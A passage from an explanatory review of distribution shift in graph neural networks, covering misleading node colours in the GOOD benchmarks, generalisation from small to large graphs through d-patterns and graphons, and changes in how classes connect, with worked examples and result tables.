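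With a random split, the 2022 network reached 77.30%. The misleading colours therefore raised in-distribution accuracy by about 13 points, and the network trained with them would have looked better than the one trained without them if tested only on familiar data. On the shifted test set, the network trained with misleading colours still scored well above the 10% expected from guessing, so it must have learned something about shape as well.

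The two shifted scores aren't directly comparable because the concept split has fewer training graphs (29,400 instead of 42,000). A stronger link between colour and digit in training, or a reversed link in the test set, would probably also have lowered the concept score.

The remedies Gui and colleagues tested hardly helped on these splits. The best reached 29.14% on the covariate split and 43.32% on the concept split, both within a percentage point of ordinary training.

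Unlike earlier results, those from 2025 show that the shift to unfamiliar colours does not have to cause a low score. The first network in the table is the sum-based GIN from the first section with an extra "virtual" node linked to all the others. The second replaces message passing with attention, which lets every node draw on every other node, with weights that depend on their features. GPS combines the two. With ordinary training, GPS lost only about 2 points on the new colour, whereas the GIN lost 50.

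It is less clear why GPS did so well. Niv and Rabin suggest that attention helps by capturing relations between distant nodes. That seems a weak explanation for colour, which is the same at near and distant nodes, and attention alone did even worse than the GIN. GPS also had seven layers to the GIN's three, lacked a virtual node, and received extra features describing each node's position in the graph. The two models had a similar number of weights, but no experiment tested the other differences separately. GPS also wasn't reliable under every training method. With Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, it had its highest in-distribution accuracy, 92.81%, but only 56.41% on the new colour.

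Niv and Rabin also measured the distance between the representations of familiar and new colours, using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical. The distance was 0.203 for the attention-only network. Reducing this distance does not help if the digits within the distributions are still mixed up. DANN, a training method designed to make representations from different environments indistinguishable, reduced it to 0.038, but accuracy on the new colour fell from 23.43% to 22.68%.

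GOOD also has a small node-level colour test, GOOD-CBAS. The task is to identify a node's position in a house-shaped motif, or recognise that it lies outside one. The node's colour is irrelevant. Ordinary training scored 99.43% on a random split, 76.00% on new colours, and 82.36% on the concept split, where a link between colour and label disappeared. Xu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion*, raised accuracy on the concept split to 88.57%, compared with 82.43% for ordinary training in their table. Their model adds a second branch to a GCN to represent uncertainty about each node. The test set in GOOD's version of the split has only 140 nodes, so the gain amounts to about nine nodes.

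### Word variety in Cora

Performance drops much less on GOOD-Cora, where the features record which words a paper contains and the task is to assign the paper to one of 70 subjects. Gui and colleagues split the papers by the variety of their words. On the covariate split, ordinary training reached 70.43% in distribution and 64.86% out of distribution. On the concept split, it reached 66.05% and 64.60%.

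The loss is probably smaller because a paper with an unusual number of words still contains mostly familiar ones, and "theorem" or "protein" indicates the same subjects as before. A new colour, by contrast, affects every node of a digit. The concept split is also a weak test because it links word variety only to two large groups of subjects, so the spurious clue is of little help in identifying the correct one of the 70. The in-distribution accuracy supports this, since it is no higher than on a random split (69.41%), whereas for the coloured digits it was higher.

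The word split also changes the connections between classes to some extent, but Liu and colleagues regard it as mostly feature shift, and their experiments support this. When they adjusted the weights of edges in the training graph to match the connections in the test graph, accuracy on the word split barely changed, from 64.35% to 64.34%. The same adjustment raised accuracy from 53.28% to 55.27% when they split the papers by number of neighbours.

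Newer methods have made little difference on the concept split. In the 2026 comparison by Xu and colleagues, ordinary training scored 64.03% and the best of 14 methods, their own, scored 64.81%, a gain of 0.78 points. Ordinary training had scored 64.60% in 2022, 0.57 points higher than in 2026, so differences in experimental set-up can evidently matter almost as much as the choice of method. *CGRL* (2026), which introduces another training method, reports a clear improvement over its competitors on the covariate splits of GOOD-Cora, but such gains are meaningful mainly within one set of experiments.

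### How much an extreme offset proves

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) found much larger performance losses in *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure*. They generated graphs in which each node has six normally distributed features and links to the five nodes with the most similar features. Each node's label is a weighted sum of its own features plus a little noise. They trained four networks on 500-node graphs, then tested them on 200-node graphs in which they had shifted the features by about five standard deviations and rescaled their spread. The mean squared error rose by a factor of 48 to 316.

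Yan and colleagues explain that averaging over neighbours smooths out independent errors in the training labels but does not protect against a drift that affects every node, which agrees with the example at the start of this section. However, we can infer little about real graphs from the size of the increase, because five standard deviations is an artificial amount. They describe it as a stress test, not a model of any particular event.

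The large factors are also partly due to the change in the labels. If all six features rise by five standard deviations, the average label rises by about 45, which is 12 times the labels' standard deviation in training. A model that always predicted the average training label would then have a squared error above 2,000, whereas the four networks had errors between 165 and 805. The correlation between predictions and labels is more informative, because adding a constant to every label doesn't affect it. It fell from 0.75–0.84 to 0.09–0.23, so the networks had largely lost the ability to rank the nodes.

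Even this failure may have more to do with the choice of model than with the drift. Each label depends only on the node's own features, through a formula that the shift doesn't change. An ordinary linear regression on those features should therefore predict almost perfectly before and after the shift, but Yan and colleagues didn't include one. Without a model that ignores the graph, we can't tell from their experiment how much message passing contributed to the failure.

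They also tested no offset between zero and the extreme one, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In the two-class example, averaging went from clearly better than ignoring the graph to clearly worse as the drop grew from 0.3 to 0.8 standard deviations of the noise. Both values are far below the extreme offset they tested.

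## Size shift: when graphs are larger than those seen in training

Size shift is a change in the number of nodes per graph between training and use. Models are often trained on small graphs and applied to larger ones because small graphs are easier to label. Exact answers to many optimisation problems take far too long to compute on large graphs, and human annotators struggle with complex networks. A graph neural network can run on the larger graphs, but its weights were fitted to the neighbourhoods and totals that occur in small graphs, so it may give wrong answers when these differ.

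### What reaches a node through d layers

*From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues, 2021) introduced the d-pattern to describe the information about a node's surroundings that a network with d layers can use. A node's 0-pattern is its own feature, which must come from a finite list, such as the chemical elements. Its 1-pattern is its feature together with the number of neighbours that have each feature. In ethanol, the 1-pattern of the middle atom is "carbon, with one carbon neighbour and one oxygen neighbour". In general, a node's d-pattern is its (d − 1)-pattern together with the number of neighbours that have each (d − 1)-pattern.

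If every node has the same feature, a node's 1-pattern is its number of neighbours, and its 2-pattern adds the number of neighbours that each neighbour has. The table applies this to the four-node graph from the first section, in which a, b and c form a triangle and d is connected only to c. It then adds a fifth node, e, connected only to d. The entry "3 (1, 2, 2)" means that a node has three neighbours, which themselves have one, two and two neighbours.

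| Node | 1-pattern | 2-pattern | 1-pattern with e | 2-pattern with e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 (2, 3) | 2 | 2 (2, 3) |
| b | 2 | 2 (2, 3) | 2 | 2 (2, 3) |
| c | 3 | 3 (1, 2, 2) | 3 | 3 (2, 2, 2) |
| d | 1 | 1 (3) | 2 | 2 (1, 3) |
| e | – | – | 1 | 1 (2) |

The larger graph has no new 1-pattern, because the smaller one already had nodes with one, two and three neighbours. But c, d and e all have 2-patterns that didn't occur in the smaller one. The same growth can therefore be harmless for a one-layer network but expose a two-layer network to new patterns. If e were connected to c instead, c would have four neighbours, which is a new pattern even for one layer.

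Yehudai and colleagues restate an earlier result in terms of d-patterns. A network with d layers gives the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern, so nodes a and b get the same representation however many layers the network has. Conversely, they prove that for any finite set of d-patterns and any choice of one output per pattern, some network with d message-passing layers and two ordinary layers produces exactly those outputs. A network that gives correct outputs for the patterns in small graphs may therefore return any output for a new pattern.

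Two nodes can have the same d-pattern but different surroundings. In a ring of six identical nodes, every node has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on. The same is true in two separate triangles of such nodes, so message passing gives a node in the ring the same representation as a node in a triangle.

### Perfect on small graphs, wrong on large ones

Yehudai and colleagues prove that a network can be exactly right on every small graph and still have an arbitrarily large error on every large one. The result applies to any graph-level regression task that a network with d layers can solve, provided every large graph contains at least one node whose d-pattern never occurs in the small graphs. The network that fails needs at most d + 3 layers.

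We can take a network that solves the task and add a component that outputs 0 for every pattern in the small graphs and some number K for every other pattern. On a small graph, the component adds 0 to the sum readout, so the answer stays correct. On a large graph, at least one node contributes K, so the answer is off by at least K, and we can choose K freely.

On node-level tasks, a network can fail on large graphs even if none of their patterns is completely new, because it can be wrong on exactly those patterns that are rare in small graphs and common in large ones. In random graphs where each pair of nodes has an edge with probability 0.1, the average node has about 10 neighbours when there are 100 nodes, and about 4% of nodes have 16 or more. With 200 nodes, the average is about 20, and about 85% of nodes have 16 or more. For any node-level task that a one-layer network can solve, some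 network therefore misclassifies only about 4% of the nodes in the small graphs but at least 85% of those in the large ones.

### Counting edges

Yehudai and colleagues show how easily this can go wrong with the task of counting a graph's edges. Give every node the feature 1, and let one layer without a non-linear step output w₁ + b + w₂ × (number of neighbours) for each node, where b is a constant that training also adjusts. Every edge adds a neighbour at both of its ends, so on a graph with N nodes and m edges the sum readout gives

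N (w₁ + b) + 2m w₂.

If w₁ + b = 0 and w₂ = ½, this equals m for graphs of any size. But if every training graph has 100 nodes and 500 edges, many other weights fit equally well. The table shows two of them.

| w₁ + b | w₂ | 100 nodes, 500 edges | 200 nodes, 1,000 edges | 200 nodes, 2,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 5 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

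The network in the bottom row ignores the edges and multiplies the number of nodes by five. It is still right on a graph with twice as many nodes if the average number of neighbours stays at 10. It fails when that average rises to about 20, as in the random graphs above, where the expected number of edges grows from 495 to 1,990.

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves to the solution nearest to its random starting weights. When all training graphs have the same ratio of nodes to edges, the probability that this solution is correct is zero, but the error can be small. If training starts from w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −0.3 and b = 0, it ends with w₁ + b ≈ 0.65 and w₂ ≈ 0.44, and the network predicts 1,871 edges instead of 2,000. If all weights start at zero, it predicts 1,980.

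Penalising large weights, a common way to make networks generalise better, doesn't reliably help. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours the solution that misses 20 edges over the correct one, but a penalty on their absolute values favours the correct one if the graphs average more than one neighbour per node, as most do. More varied training data work better in this simple case, since only the correct weights fit graphs with different ratios of nodes to edges. But Yehudai and colleagues report that deeper networks can fail on new sizes even after training on a wide variety of sizes.

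### Does training find the bad solutions?

A proof that bad weights exist gives little indication of how often training finds them. Even without a shift, large networks can memorise a training set and be wrong on everything else, but in practice this usually doesn't happen.

Yehudai and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which a perfect solution was certain to exist. They labeled graphs with the outputs of a "teacher" network that had random weights, then trained a "student" network to reproduce those labels. The student had the same design as the teacher but twice the width, so some setting of its weights had to be correct on graphs of every size. They trained on random graphs with 40 to 50 nodes and an edge probability of 0.3, and the students' error on new graphs of that size was practically zero.

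The error rose steadily as the test graphs grew to 150 nodes at the same edge probability, and the problem persisted up to 500 nodes. The student networks did much better on the larger graphs when Yehudai and colleagues lowered the edge probability to keep the average number of neighbours the same. Adding larger graphs to the training set also reduced the error. The student networks did worse with more layers, as we would expect if unfamiliar patterns are the cause.

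The most informative test varied the edge probability from 0.05 to 0.5 in graphs of 100 nodes, at least twice as many as in the training graphs. The error was lowest at 0.15, where the average node has about 15 neighbours, close to the 12 to 15 in the training graphs. Since the test graphs were all the same size, the differences in error must come from how their nodes were connected.

These results held for other tasks, such as finding the size of the largest clique (a group of nodes that all link to each other), and for other types of graph and network. But they come mostly from artificial labels. A network with random weights and a sum readout produces labels that depend heavily on the number of neighbours, whereas a real property may depend on it less.

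### What a network does outside its training range

The existence proof allows any output for an unfamiliar pattern, but trained networks behave more predictably. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied feedforward networks with ReLU, which are also the building blocks of graph neural networks. They proved that along any straight line from the origin, the output of a two-layer network soon becomes linear once the input leaves the training range. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps, but their experiments with ordinary networks showed the same behaviour, with a straight line explaining more than 99% of the variation in the outputs.

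For example, suppose a network learns to square numbers between 0 and 10. If it continues beyond 10 in a straight line, with the curve's slope at 10, it will give 300 for an input of 20, when the right answer is 400. A linear target causes no such error, provided the training data extend in every direction from the origin.

Xu and colleagues infer that a graph neural network is more likely to succeed on larger graphs if its design already contains the non-linear steps of the task, so that it has to learn only linear ones. One test was to find the largest number of neighbours of any node in a graph. With a sum readout, the last layers have to recover a maximum from a total, which isn't a linear operation, and they prove that such a network won't extrapolate well. If the readout instead takes the maximum over nodes, the network only has to count neighbours, and it can extrapolate.

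Even a model with the right design needs suitable training graphs. If every training graph is a cycle, every node has two neighbours, so a model can fit them all by always answering "2". Xu and colleagues found that models had higher errors when trained on cycles, ladders and graphs where every node has four neighbours than when trained on trees or general random graphs.

The same reasoning applies to shortest paths. The Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates each node's distance from the start. It adds each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting edge, then takes the smallest total. A network that takes a minimum over neighbours instead of a sum has to learn only the addition. But such designs require a known algorithm for the task. There is no comparable algorithm for predicting whether a molecule is toxic, so it is harder to say which non-linear steps a network for that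 task should contain.

### Sums, means and how the graph grows

Sums grow with the number of values added and means don't, but whether means are safer for larger graphs depends on how the graph grows and what the label measures. In the next table, every node has the feature 1, and a layer summarises a typical node's neighbours in three ways.

| Summary of neighbours | 100 nodes, 10 neighbours each | 200 nodes, 20 neighbours each | 200 nodes, 10 neighbours each |
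|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum divided by N | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

As the graph grows, the sum stays the same if nodes keep the same number of neighbours, and the sum divided by N stays the same if the density does. The mean always stays the same here because it ignores the number of neighbours, so a network that uses it can't count edges or measure density without further features.

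The readout involves a similar choice. Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, compared sum, mean and maximum on sets of points, which are in effect graphs without edges. They trained on small sets and tested on larger ones. The mean did best when the label was a statistical property of the distribution the points came from, and the maximum did best when the label was the greatest distance of any point from the origin. The sum suited neither task because neither label grows in proportion to the number of points. A sum would suit a label that does, such as a molecule's total mass.

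### Graphs that share a limit

Graph neural networks provably generalize from small graphs to large ones under some conditions. Most proofs of this use graphons, which are functions W(x, y) with values between 0 and 1, defined for all x and y between 0 and 1. To generate a graph from a graphon, we give each node a random position between 0 and 1 and link nodes at positions x and y with probability W(x, y). If W is 0.3 when x and y lie in the same half of the interval and 0.05 otherwise, the graph has two communities, whatever its size. If W is 0.1 everywhere, we get the random graphs from the earlier example.

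Levin and colleagues show that two properties of a network are enough for transfer. One is compatibility, which means that the network gives the same output for graphs that count as the same object at different sizes. For graphs with a common graphon, the output must stay the same when every node is replaced by k copies, each linked to all copies of the original's neighbours. A network that sums over neighbours is not compatible, because the copying gives every node k times as many neighbours. Dividing the sum by N, the number of nodes, can make the network compatible, since N also becomes k times as large.

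The other property is continuity, which means that graphs that are close to each other must have similar outputs. Closeness is usually measured by the cut distance, which compares the density of links between any two groups of nodes after matching the two graphs as well as possible. *Higher-Order Graphon Neural Networks* (Herbst and Jegelka, 2025) shows why the measure matters with the example of a random graph with edge probability ½. Every entry of its adjacency matrix is 0 or 1, so each entry differs from the graphon W = ½ by ½, however large the graph is. But the density of links between any two large groups of nodes approaches ½ as the graph grows, so the graph converges to W in cut distance.

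Levin and colleagues illustrated the difference with untrained networks. When every pair of nodes was linked with weight ½, a compatible but discontinuous network gave the same output at every graph size. On random graphs with edge probability ½, its outputs didn't approach that value as the graphs grew, but the outputs of networks that were both compatible and continuous did.

If a network has both properties, its outputs on graphs of sizes n and m from the same graphon get closer as n and m grow. Levin and colleagues also bound the gap between the average loss on training graphs of size n and the expected loss in the limit of infinite size. The bound goes to zero only if the number of training graphs and their size both increase, so adding more graphs with 20 nodes isn't enough. The bound is looser when the network's output responds more steeply to changes in the graph.

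Herbst and Jegelka quote a general result that the expected cut distance between a graph with n nodes and its graphon is at most 15/√(log n). For this bound to fall below 0.1, n would need thousands of digits. Random graphs with a constant edge probability converge much faster, but for an arbitrary graphon, the theory alone gives no useful guarantee at realistic sizes.

Levin and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Any-Dimensional Learning by Sampling*, ask when the largest error on inputs up to size n also limits the error on inputs of every size. They measure the distance between two graphs by repeatedly drawing k random nodes from each, for every k, and comparing the distributions of the small graphs these nodes form. They require the target and the learned function to be continuous with respect to such a distance. They also require that, for any desired accuracy, a finite collection of inputs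 comes close to every possible input, so that small graphs can approximate large ones.

Drawing nodes with replacement suits dense graphs, because making copies of every node doesn't change the distribution of the draws. It works poorly for comparing sparse graphs, where two randomly drawn nodes are almost never linked. For these, Levin and Chandrasekaran propose methods that are unaffected by adding isolated nodes. One of them merges the nodes at random into k groups and adds up the connections within and between the groups.

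### Why both theories can hold

Both theories apply to random graphs with an edge probability of 0.1. Graphs with 100 nodes and graphs with 200 nodes have mostly different d-patterns, so a network can be right on one size and wrong on the other. They also share a graphon, so a suitable network must give similar outputs on both.

Herbst and Jegelka explain the apparent conflict by separating extrapolation to arbitrary graphs from transfer between graphs with similar structure, such as graphs that share a graphon. That is part of the answer, but here the graphs are the same in both cases, and the network and the label differ. Yehudai and colleagues consider networks that sum over neighbours, for which the typical input doubles from 10 to 20. Levin and colleagues' conditions exclude these networks and admit ones whose typical input stays at 0.1. D-patterns are also an all-or-nothing measure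 of novelty. If no node in the training graphs has more than 20 neighbours, a node with 21 is as new as one with 2,100. Continuity, by contrast, requires a network to treat a node with 21 neighbours much like one with 20.

Continuity also restricts what a network can learn. The number of edges grows from 495 to 1,990 although the graphon stays the same, so no network that meets Levin and colleagues' conditions can count edges at both sizes. Such a network could learn the density, which stays at 0.1. The graphon results therefore help only if the label also stays nearly the same for large and small graphs from one graphon.

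A stable output isn't necessarily correct, either. In another experiment, Levin and colleagues trained networks to predict, for each node, a weighted density of the triangles it belongs to. An ordinary message-passing network met the conditions for transfer but did badly, because message passing can't detect triangles. A network that met the conditions and could also measure triangles had the lowest error on large graphs.

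Many real graphs don't fit the graphon model. An atom in a molecule rarely has more than four bonds, and the number of friends a person has doesn't grow in proportion to the size of the social network. As such graphs grow, their density falls towards zero, and their graphon also approaches zero and no longer distinguishes one network from another.

### Social and biological graphs

Yehudai and colleagues also ran experiments on seven real datasets with two classes each, training on the smallest 50% of graphs and testing on the largest 10%. The second column of the table gives the total variation distance between the d-patterns of small and large graphs, which is 0 if each pattern is equally common in both groups and 1 if the groups share no patterns.

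| Dataset | Distance between patterns | Accuracy on small graphs | Accuracy on large graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer (social) | 1 | 56.5% | 41.1% |
| Twitch (social) | 1 | 69.7% | 60.5% |
| IMDB-B (social) | 0.99 | 63.2% | 55.9% |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.16 | 75.5% | 65.9% |
| NCI109 (molecules) | 0.16 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| D&D (proteins) | 0.15 | 71.1% | 76.3% |

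Accuracy fell by 7 to 15 points on five datasets and rose slightly on the other two. The distance between patterns doesn't predict these changes well. Accuracy fell as much on NCI1 as on Twitch, although NCI1's small and large graphs have mostly the same patterns, and it didn't fall on Proteins despite a larger distance. Something other than new d-patterns must matter for molecules.

*Size Generalization of Graph Neural Networks on Biological Data* (Li, Koutra and Yan, 2023) suggests that the relevant difference between small and large graphs is the length of their cycles, such as the rings in a molecule. Small graphs lack the long cycles that occur in large ones, and d-patterns don't record cycle lengths. For example, a ring of six nodes and two separate triangles have the same d-patterns if all their nodes have the same features.

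Li and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of graphs' normalised adjacency matrices, which lie between −1 and 1 and affect how features spread through a graph. In five biological datasets, the distance between the eigenvalue distributions of two graphs was 162% to 208% greater for graphs of different sizes than for graphs of similar size. When they removed just enough edges to break every cycle, this relative gap widened by 6 to 53 percentage points. When they inserted nodes to lengthen the cycles in small graphs to match those in large graphs, the gap narrowed by 31 to 41 points.

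The narrowing is weaker evidence than it seems, because about four fifths of the gap remained and the distance between graphs of different sizes hardly changed. In BBBP, a dataset of molecules, that distance went from 0.00566 to 0.00565. The relative gap shrank because graphs of similar size became less alike, and the average distance between them rose from 0.00184 to 0.00211. The same happened in the other four datasets. However, Li and colleagues found that adding the same number of nodes and edges at random narrowed the gap less, so cycle length probably has some effect of its own.

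They then trained networks on small graphs and tested them on graphs 2 to 10 times as large. They chose the large test graphs class by class to keep the class proportions equal, because taking the largest graphs overall would have changed the proportions severely. Yehudai and colleagues did not correct for this in their split, and three of their datasets are the same, so label shift may explain part of the changes in accuracy in their results.

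The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases the model finds. The GCN is the averaging network from the first section. The MLP is an ordinary network that processes each node's features without using the edges.

| Dataset | GCN, small | GCN, large | MLP, small | MLP, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 91.4 | 68.6 | 90.4 | 55.6 |
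| BACE | 63.7 | 28.7 | 61.1 | 21.1 |
| PROTEINS | 72.4 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 21.6 |
| NCI1 | 54.9 | 28.8 | 36.4 | 3.4 |
| NCI109 | 60.8 | 30.5 | 35.9 | 4.7 |

The GCN lost 29 points on average and the MLP 31. The MLP doesn't use edges, so unfamiliar cycles can't have affected its layers, and a good part of the drop may have another cause. One possible cause is the readout, which in all these networks took the maximum over the nodes. A maximum tends to rise as a graph gains nodes, even if the new nodes are of familiar kinds.

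Information about cycles improved the GCN's performance on large graphs. Its average score rose by 4.5 points when Li and colleagues lengthened cycles in some of the training graphs, and by 8.4 points, from 39.4 to 47.8, when they used an attention mechanism to give it each node's average cycle length. The higher score was still about 21 points below the GCN's original score on small graphs. Differences in cycle length therefore explain some of the failure on biological graphs, but probably not most of it.

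### Size splits in GOOD

The GOOD benchmark splits one synthetic dataset and three molecular datasets by graph size. The table gives the results Gui and colleagues reported in 2022 for ordinary training (ERM). The covariate columns show results for graph sizes absent from the training set, and the concept columns show results when the relationship between size and label changes.

| Dataset and measure | Covariate, ID | Covariate, OOD | Concept, ID | Concept, OOD |
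|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif, accuracy | 92.28% | 51.74% | 91.73% | 70.75% |
| HIV, ROC-AUC | 83.72% | 59.94% | 88.05% | 63.26% |
| PCBA, average precision | 34.31% | 17.86% | 32.54% | 15.36% |
| ZINC, error (lower is better) | 0.1199 | 0.2427 | 0.1315 | 0.1403 |

ROC-AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen active molecule above a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing scores 50%. On molecules of unfamiliar size, the HIV model lost about 70% of its advantage over guessing. On PCBA, which covers 128 laboratory tests of molecules, the model's score fell by about half on both splits.

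On ZINC, where the task is to predict a measure of solubility, the error doubled on the split with unfamiliar sizes but rose by only 7% on the split that changed the link between size and solubility. The network seems to have relied little on size in its predictions, and to have failed on the first split because it had no training molecules of the new sizes.

In Motif's covariate split, the training graphs have small bases and the test graphs have the largest ones, while the motifs stay the same. Gui and colleagues used a mean readout, so the drop of more than 40 points can't come from a total that grows with the graph. The mean may be part of the problem, because the motif, the only part of the graph that matters for the label, makes up less of the average as the base grows. A 5-node motif is a quarter of the graph when the base has 15 nodes, but only a twentieth when the base has 95. A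 sum readout would preserve the motif's contribution but add a much larger one from the base.

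## Structural shift: when nodes connect differently

Structural shift is a change in how the nodes of a graph connect. It can occur even between graphs of the same size whose features have the same distribution. In a social network, people may start to keep fewer friends, which lowers their degree (the number of neighbours a node has). In a molecule, a motif that determines activity may appear on an unfamiliar base, such as a new ring system. The nodes that need predictions may also be in a different part of the graph from the labelled ones, for example on the outskirts instead of at the centre. Finally, the pattern of links between classes may change, as when papers in one field start to cite other fields.

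Changes in degree, base and position mainly expose a graph neural network to neighbourhoods that were rare or absent in training. A change in how classes mix can reduce accuracy more, because a neighbourhood that was common in training may then go with a different label.

### Homophily and a vote among neighbours

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label. *On Performance Discrepancies Across Local Homophily Levels in Graph Neural Networks* (Loveland, Heimann and colleagues, 2023) defines a graph's global homophily as the share of its edges that join two nodes of the same class. A node's local homophily is the share of its neighbours in its own class. In the four-node graph from the first section, a, b and c form a triangle and d is connected only to c. If a and b belong to one class and c and d to another, two of the four edges join nodes of the same class, so global homophily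 is 0.5. Local homophily is 1/2 at a and b, 1/3 at c and 1 at d. A graph in which most edges join different classes is called heterophilous.

The next example uses invented numbers. A graph has two equally common classes, and a simple model uses the true labels of each node's neighbours to assign the node to the most common class among them, breaking ties with a coin toss. In the training graph, each node has ten neighbours, each with an 80% chance of sharing the node's class. The other rows show test graphs. The last column gives a measure of the shift, explained below.

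| Neighbours per node | Chance that a neighbour shares the class | Accuracy of the vote | CSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (training graph) | 80% | 98% | 0 |
| 5 | 80% | 94% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 60% | 73% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 20% | 2% | 1.88 |

The features don't change in any row. With five or two neighbours, the majority vote is still the best rule available, and it does worse only because there are fewer votes. It's also the best rule at 60%, where each vote is less reliable. At 20%, the neighbours are exactly as informative as in the training graph. Predicting the opposite of the majority vote would be right 98% of the time, but nothing in the training data would suggest doing so.

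The example also shows the difference between covariate shift and concept shift. Suppose a node has eight neighbours in class 1 and two in class 2. The probability that it belongs to class 1 is 99.98% in the training graph, 92% if neighbours have a 60% chance of sharing a class, and 0.02% if they have a 20% chance. A change in homophily changes P(Y | G), so it is a concept shift. If only the number of neighbours changes, the shift is a covariate shift, because any given set of neighbour classes still implies the same probabilities.

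### Measuring conditional structure shift

Conditional structure shift (CSS) is, as before, a change in how nodes of given classes connect. Liu and colleagues base their score on the probability that a random node in class i links to a random node in class j:

B(i, j) = edges between i and j / (nodes in i × nodes in j).

If this probability is S in the training graph and T in the test graph, the pair contributes

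½ ( |S − T| / S + |S − T| / T ),

and the CSS score is the average over all pairs of classes. When the chance of a shared class falls from 80% to 60% in the example, the average node goes from eight neighbours in its own class to six, and from two in the other class to four. The first change contributes 0.29 and the second 0.75, so the score is 0.52.

The score responds to any change in these probabilities, including one that affects all classes alike. In the table, a drop from ten neighbours to two scores higher than a complete reversal of homophily, although the vote is right 80% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. The score also depends on graph size. If a graph doubles in size while every node keeps ten neighbours of the same kinds, each probability halves and the score is 0.75. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that the classes mix differently.

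This affects how to interpret scores on real data. The citation graph Arxiv contains computer science papers in 40 subject areas. When Liu and colleagues split it by degree, it scored 2.61, equivalent to every probability differing by a factor of about 5.4. Some of that difference must come directly from sorting the nodes by degree. Two citation networks from the databases ACM and DBLP scored 7.43, a factor of about 15. Link density can't be the main reason here, because DBLP's is only about 16% higher than ACM's. Either the subjects cite each other differently, or a few pairs of subjects with hardly any links dominate the average.

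Liu and colleagues also tested CSS on random graphs with three classes of 1,000 nodes each, varying only the training graph. In every graph, two nodes of the same class had a 2% chance of a link. In the test graph, nodes of different classes had a 0.2% chance, so about 83% of a node's neighbours shared its class.

| Chance of a link between classes in training | Neighbours sharing the class in training | Accuracy on the test graph |
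|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.6% | 62% | 89.7% |
| 1.0% | 50% | 57.3% |
| 1.6% | 38% | 36.5% |

In the last row, ordinary training (ERM) did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. A network trained on a graph similar to the test graph classified every test node correctly, so the test graph must have contained enough information. It was also more homophilous than the training graph in the last three rows. The experiment doesn't completely isolate homophily, though, because nodes in the last training graph had about 52 neighbours on average, compared with 24 in the test graph.

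### One neighbourhood, two labels

Liu and colleagues prove that, for some shifts, a model can't do well if it treats both graphs alike. Their example has two classes of equal size. A node's feature reveals its class with some fixed probability and is otherwise blank. The task is to classify the blank nodes with a one-layer network, so the only useful evidence comes from their neighbours. The features and class proportions are the same in both graphs, and only the link probabilities differ. With 1,000 nodes in each class, the average numbers of neighbours could be as follows:

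| | Neighbours in class 0 | Neighbours in class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training graph, node in class 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Training graph, node in class 1 | 20 | 10 |
| Test graph, node in class 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Test graph, node in class 1 | 20 | 20 |

A node with about 20 neighbours of each class belongs to class 0 in the training graph and to class 1 in the test graph. Suppose the network correctly assigns a share *a* of the class 0 training nodes to class 0. The class 1 test nodes have neighbourhoods with the same distribution, so the network wrongly assigns the same share of them to class 0. Each class makes up half the nodes, so the training error is at least (1 − *a*)/2 and the test error at least *a*/2, which add up to at least 0.5. If the test error is no lower than the training error, which Liu and colleagues consider a reasonable assumption, the test error must be at least 0.25.

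The result is even worse for a well-trained network. If its training error is close to zero, *a* is close to 1 and its test error is at least about 0.5.

A network that is allowed to process the test graph differently from the training graph can bring the error close to zero. It can count the neighbours whose features reveal that they are in class 0 and subtract those whose features reveal class 1. In the test graph, this difference is zero on average for nodes in class 1. For nodes in class 0 it grows in proportion to the size of the graph, while random variation grows only with the square root of the size. Low error therefore requires a large, dense graph. If 40% of nodes reveal their class, the rule misclassifies nearly a third of the test nodes in the example. In a graph ten times as large, where nodes have 400 to 500 neighbours, it misclassifies about 7%. The proof also doesn't show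 how to find the right rule without test labels.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues restated the bound for any shared graph neural network, without mentioning the restriction to one layer or the assumption about the two errors. But the proof doesn't cover two-layer networks. Such a network also responds to the degrees of a node's neighbours, which are higher in the test graph, so it could tell the two kinds of node apart. It still wouldn't have learned from the training labels which labels go with the new neighbourhoods.

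A problem in particle physics inspired the bound. At the Large Hadron Collider, protons meet in bunches, so detectors record particles from the collision of interest along with particles from other collisions nearby. Physicists can represent the particles as nodes and link those that are close together. They usually know which collision a charged particle came from, and want to work this out for the neutral ones. They often train models on simulations, where the number of other collisions may differ from the real experiment.

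With 30 other collisions instead of 10, their particles are more common everywhere, even around particles from the main collision. Having them as neighbours is therefore weaker evidence that a particle also came from another collision. In an example from the 2024 paper, two neutral particles each have one neighbour from the main collision and one from another, but their labels differ because the number of collisions is different.

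The real task is less clear-cut than the theoretical example. In one of the simulated processes, the share of particles from the main collision drops from about 74% with 10 other collisions to 22% with 30. This is a large label shift, and it works against the effect of the neighbours. In the 2023 experiments, reweighting the training graph's edges to correct for CSS raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points, from baselines of 68% to 71%. This suggests that either CSS is a modest part of the difficulty here or the correction removed only a little of it.

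### Nodes that differ from the rest of their graph

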